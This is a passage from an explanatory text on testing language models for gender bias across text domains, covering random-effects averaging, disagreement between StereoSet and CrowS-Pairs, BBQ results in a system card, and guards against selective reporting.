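An average over domains, like one over context categories, can hide opposite preferences. Suppose a model's log-odds scores for "he" over "she" are 0.5 on Wikipedia, 0.1 on news, −0.4 on novels and 0.2 on forum posts. The mean is 0.10, which corresponds to "he" being only 1.1 times as probable as "she". But "he" is 1.6 times as probable as "she" on Wikipedia, and "she" is 1.5 times as probable as "he" in novels. A report should give all four scores, or at least the mean and a measure of spread, such as the standard deviation (0.37 here).

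When the intended use is known, the mean should weight each domain by how often that kind of text occurs in that use. If 70% of the text resembles Wikipedia and the other three domains make up 10% each, the weighted score is 0.34, more than three times the unweighted mean.

Guo and Caliskan (2020), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, offer a statistical method for scores that vary with context. Their Contextualized Embedding Association Test, like Husse and Spitz's method, extends the Word Embedding Association Test to words in context. They collected sentences containing the test's names and words from 500 million Reddit comments. They then drew one sentence at random for each name or word, calculated the effect size, and repeated this 10,000 times to get a distribution of effect sizes instead of a single result.

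To summarise the distribution, they used a random-effects model, a method for combining studies whose true effects may differ:

combined effect = sum of (v × d) ÷ sum of v

v = 1 ÷ (V + σ²)

Here *d* is the effect size of one draw, V is its variance, and σ² is the variance between draws that V does not explain. A method that assumed a single true effect would leave out σ².

The same formulas can combine domains. Suppose each of the four invented scores has a standard error of 0.1, so V is 0.01. The variance of the four scores is 0.14, and because they are equally precise, σ² is 0.14 − 0.01 = 0.13, so almost all of the variation is between domains. The mean has a standard error of √(0.14 ÷ 4) = 0.19, which gives an approximate 95% interval of 0.10 ± 0.37. Leaving out σ² would give 0.10 ± 0.10, which is far too narrow for domains the tester has not tried. With only four domains, even the wider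 interval is probably too narrow.

A random-effects model also keeps a large corpus from dominating. If Wikipedia had ten times as many sentences as each of the other domains, pooling the sentences would give it ten times as much weight. A random-effects model with σ² at 0.13 would give it only about 7% more weight.

Guo and Caliskan's gender results vary considerably even though all the sentences come from Reddit. In the table, the first number in each cell comes from sentences drawn separately for each model, and the second comes from one set of sentences used for all four models. A positive value means bias in the stereotypical direction.

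| Association | ELMo | BERT | GPT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men with careers, women with family | 1.27 / 1.31 | 0.92 / 0.41 | 0.19 / 0.11 | 0.36 / 0.34 |
| Men with maths, women with arts | 0.64 / 0.71 | 0.41 / 0.20 | 0.24 / 0.23 | −0.01 / −0.14 |
| Men with science, women with arts | 0.33 / 0.51 | −0.07 / 0.17 | 0.26 / 0.35 | −0.16 / −0.05 |

BERT's results differed between the two ways of drawing sentences, although Guo and Caliskan report that the two gave similar results. With the shared sentences, BERT's career effect fell by more than half and its science effect changed direction.

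Guo and Caliskan's significance tests are less useful than their effect sizes, because the standard error shrinks as the number of draws grows, and the researchers choose that number. Even GPT-2's effect of −0.01 for maths, which was not statistically significant with 1,000 draws, was significant with 10,000. The distribution of effect sizes also covers only contexts found on Reddit, which they acknowledge reflect the biases of its users. Running the test separately on Wikipedia and on novels would show whether the two distributions differ.

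### Subject matter within a domain

Two tests can disagree even when their sentences come from the same kind of source. Crowd workers wrote the short sentences about stereotypes in both StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, so the two tests would have the same domain label. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Zakizadeh and Pilehvar, 2025) compared the gender scores of 19 masked language models on both tests. The models were versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, most of which researchers had altered to reduce bias. The correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.33.

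Zakizadeh and Pilehvar first corrected or removed faulty pairs, such as one about a young or old grandfather, which concerned age and not gender. This left 410 of the 462 pairs and raised the correlation to 0.45. They then sorted the pairs into four components of gender stereotypes:

- personality traits
- attitudes and beliefs
- roles and behaviours
- physical characteristics

Roles and behaviours made up 53.5% of CrowS-Pairs but only 22.0% of StereoSet. To balance the tests, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar weighted each pair by one divided by the number of pairs in its component, so that all four components counted equally. The correlation rose to 0.67. With a second scoring method, it rose from 0.29 to 0.35 after the corrections and to 0.57 after balancing.

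Balancing removed a composition effect that was large for some models. On CrowS-Pairs, where 50 means no preference for stereotypes, RoBERTa's score rose from 60.3 to 70.0, although neither the model nor the sentences had changed. But composition did not explain every disagreement between the tests. ALBERT scored 50.3 on CrowS-Pairs and 62.2 on StereoSet before balancing, and 51.7 and 61.0 afterwards. Someone who used only CrowS-Pairs would find almost no bias in ALBERT either way. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar therefore warn that a low score on a single test does not prove that a model is fair.

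The study is good evidence that subject matter can affect a result when the domain stays the same. It did not compare domains, so it cannot show whether content matters more than domain labels. The increase in correlation is also uncertain, because many of the 19 models are closely related and Zakizadeh and Pilehvar did not test whether the increase could be due to chance.

Broad categories also miss some relevant content. The two tests agreed well on personality traits (correlation 0.79) but much less on roles and behaviours (0.30, not significant). The latter component covers both household chores and outdoor activities, which a model may treat differently. A tester should therefore label sentences by subject as well as by domain, and use narrower categories where scores vary widely.

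### Gender bias in a developer's system card

A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 uses the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) to test for gender bias. Researchers wrote BBQ's questions by hand, so the text comes from neither Wikipedia nor fiction. *Social Bias Benchmark for Generation* (2025), which adapts BBQ into a test where models write text, notes that the questions are also built from templates.

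BBQ describes two people and asks about one of them. In Anthropic's example, a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old organise a book club, and the question is who was forgetful. The ambiguous version doesn't give enough information to tell, so the right answer is that nobody can know. A second version adds that the 22-year-old could not remember some members' names, so the right answer is the 22-year-old. The bias score is positive if the model's errors follow stereotypes and negative if they go against them.

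| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Accuracy | Bias score |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous questions | 100% | 0.03% |
| Questions with a clear answer | 89.9% | −0.91% |

The small negative score means the model was slightly more likely to withhold a clear answer when that answer would confirm a stereotype. Anthropic combines gender with age, race, disability and other attributes in these scores, so a gender bias could partly cancel out an opposite bias on another attribute.

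A perfect score on BBQ's ambiguous questions suggests that a model handles direct questions well, but the same model could still make nearly all the carpenters in its stories men. BBQ lets the model answer that it cannot tell, while a story about a carpenter usually needs a name and pronouns, so the model has to choose a gender.

Anthropic's test of political bias shows how a developer could cover more kinds of writing. It uses 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political viewpoints, covering 150 topics and nine types of task. The share of even-handed responses rose from 94.9% in Mythos 5 to 98.3% in Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic attributes the increase to two types of task, humorous stories and attempts to persuade the user. A similar test for gender could pair requests about women with requests about men and report results separately for stories, factual articles and other tasks.

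### Cost, copyright and selective reporting

Testing several domains takes more work than testing one, mainly because people have to check the sentences. But the tester needs only a few hundred sentences per category. If 5% of texts are usable, as in Quiroga and colleagues' samples, finding 220 sentences about a common subject would take about 4,400 texts, which a program can filter quickly. People can then check a random sample from each domain instead of every sentence. Rare subjects take more work, and for these the tester could add rewritten templates after comparing them with the few real examples available.

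Copyright is a bigger obstacle for novels than for Wikipedia, whose licence allows reuse. Novels whose copyright has expired are free to use, and Xie and colleagues took some of the passages in Counter-GAP from Project Gutenberg. But these books are mostly old, so they may contain outdated views of women and men, and many of them are probably in a model's training data. For recent fiction, a researcher can ask publishers for permission or pay writers for new stories. New stories cost more, but the model cannot have memorized them. If the law lets researchers analyse a novel but not republish it, they can release the scores and the location of each passage without the text.

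Testing several domains also makes it easier to report only the convenient ones. With the four invented scores, a developer could publish the 0.1 from news and a critic the 0.5 from Wikipedia, and both figures would be correct. Even if a model has no bias, a tester who tries ten domains has about a 40% chance of getting at least one significant result at the 5% level.

The best protection is to publish the choice of domains, categories and scoring method before running the test, and then to report every result. A developer might still choose domains in which it already knows the model does well, so someone outside the company should choose at least one. The final report should include:

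- the source and date of each corpus, and how many books, articles or authors it includes
- the rules for selecting sentences, and the share that originally described men
- the number of sentences in each context category
- the score for each category in each domain, with a confidence interval
- the spread between domains, and the weights behind any overall score
- any known overlap with the model's training corpus
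- the name of any model that wrote or rewrote test sentences, and the instructions it received
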